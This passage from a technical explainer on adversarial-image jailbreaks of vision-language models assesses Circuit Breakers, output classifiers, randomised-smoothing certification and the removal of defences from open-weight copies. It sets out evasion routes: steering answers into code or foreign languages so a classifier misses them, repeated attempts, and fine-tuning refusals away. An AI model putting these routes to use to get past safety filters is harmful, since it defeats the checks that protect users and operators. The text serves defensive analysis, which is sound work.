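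The automatic judge sometimes misclassified gibberish as a successful jailbreak, so the researchers excluded any answer with more than 15 special characters. This correction is sensible, but it would also exclude a harmful answer with many symbols.

The attack was only partly adaptive. Rando and colleagues optimised the images against the defended model, which many evaluations fail to do. But their loss rewarded only an agreeable opening, and Circuit Breakers act mainly on what comes after it. The optimisation could make that opening almost certain without any signal about how to avoid the breakdown. An adaptive loss would also have to reward a coherent continuation or penalise activations in the altered region. Rando and colleagues suggest that future attacks combine targets for the output with targets for the activations.

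The results suggest that more effort would have helped the attack. Universal images made with the embedding shortcut worked on none of the 80 test requests when the researchers optimised them on a single request, on five when they used ten, and on eight when they used twenty. These numbers are small, but they rose with no change to the loss. The separately optimised images were also all tested with the shortcut in place, so none of these results measure how well Circuit Breakers would withstand an image uploaded to the unaltered model.

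### Checking the answer

A developer can also pass each finished answer to a classifier and block any it marks as harmful. The classifier doesn't receive the image, so the pixels can affect it only through the words the LVLM writes. Optimising an image to get an agreeable opening does not target the classifier.

An adaptive attacker would look for an image that makes the model answer in a form the classifier doesn't recognise, such as a code or a foreign language. This is plausible because white-box attacks can already control a model's exact wording, but a useful answer in code is harder to produce than one fixed sentence. The attacker may not need a special image at all. If the classifier misses 5% of harmful answers and each miss is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one harmful answer gets through.

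False alarms limit how strict the classifier can be. Suppose a cookery website bans cake recipes, and 100 of every million answers contain one. A classifier that catches 95% of the recipes and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers would block 95 recipes and 9,999 harmless answers per million. Real classifiers are less consistent than this example suggests, as the disagreement between Llama Guard and SafeBench's jury showed.

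Output classifiers also miss many attacks on honest users. A command to email someone's private text to a stranger contains no toxic words, so a developer would do better to restrict what the assistant may send.

### Certified defences

Every defence so far rests on attacks that failed, and a better attack could always overturn it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many copies of an image with different random noise and returns the most common label. Moving the original image slightly hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no attack can change the result within a Euclidean distance of

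$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The proof covers every possible attack, adaptive or not, so obfuscated gradients are irrelevant.

A distance of 0.58 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows a change of about 0.4 brightness levels to each. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a distance of 24.3. Certifying that distance with the same share of votes would require a $\sigma$ of about 10, ten times the full range from black to white, and the noise would hide the picture completely. Certification is also slow. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a label has 99% of the votes takes nearly 700 runs, even if every run agrees.

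Randomised smoothing is also harder to apply to open-ended text, because it needs a short list of possible outputs to vote on. Two noisy copies of a photograph may produce "A brown dog on a beach" and "A dog is standing on the sand", which a vote would count as different answers. A developer could have a classifier label each answer "harmful" or "harmless" and vote on the labels. The certificate would then guarantee that the majority verdict stays the same, but the verdict would be only as accurate as the classifier. Xu and colleagues note that most smoothing methods for LVLMs apply to specific architectures and classification tasks. PDA borrows the idea of voting from randomised smoothing but varies the question instead of the image, so it gives no guarantee about how far an attacker can change the pixels.

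A certificate also guarantees only that small changes to an image will not change the output. This protects a photograph that a third party might tamper with. If a user uploads a jailbreak image made from scratch, there is no original to protect, and the certificate would show only that slightly different versions of that image get the same answer.

### Defences and open weights

Noise, compression, purification, rewritten questions and output classifiers run outside the model. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out, usually by deleting a few lines of code, so they cannot stop a user from jailbreaking a private copy. Adversarial training and Circuit Breakers are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but a user with the weights can train the model further, which may undo these defences, or train it to stop refusing.

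Filters on images and answers matter when a company runs an open model inside its own product, because the attacker can't see them or switch them off. Malik and colleagues recommend adding noise in this situation. The secrecy may not last, because the usual defences are few and well known. An attacker can optimise an image to work against several of them at once, then upload it to see whether it does.

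Even on a private machine, filters are more useful against third-party attacks than against attacks by the user. Someone whose assistant reads web pages wants it to ignore a stranger's adversarial image, so they have good reason to leave the filters on.
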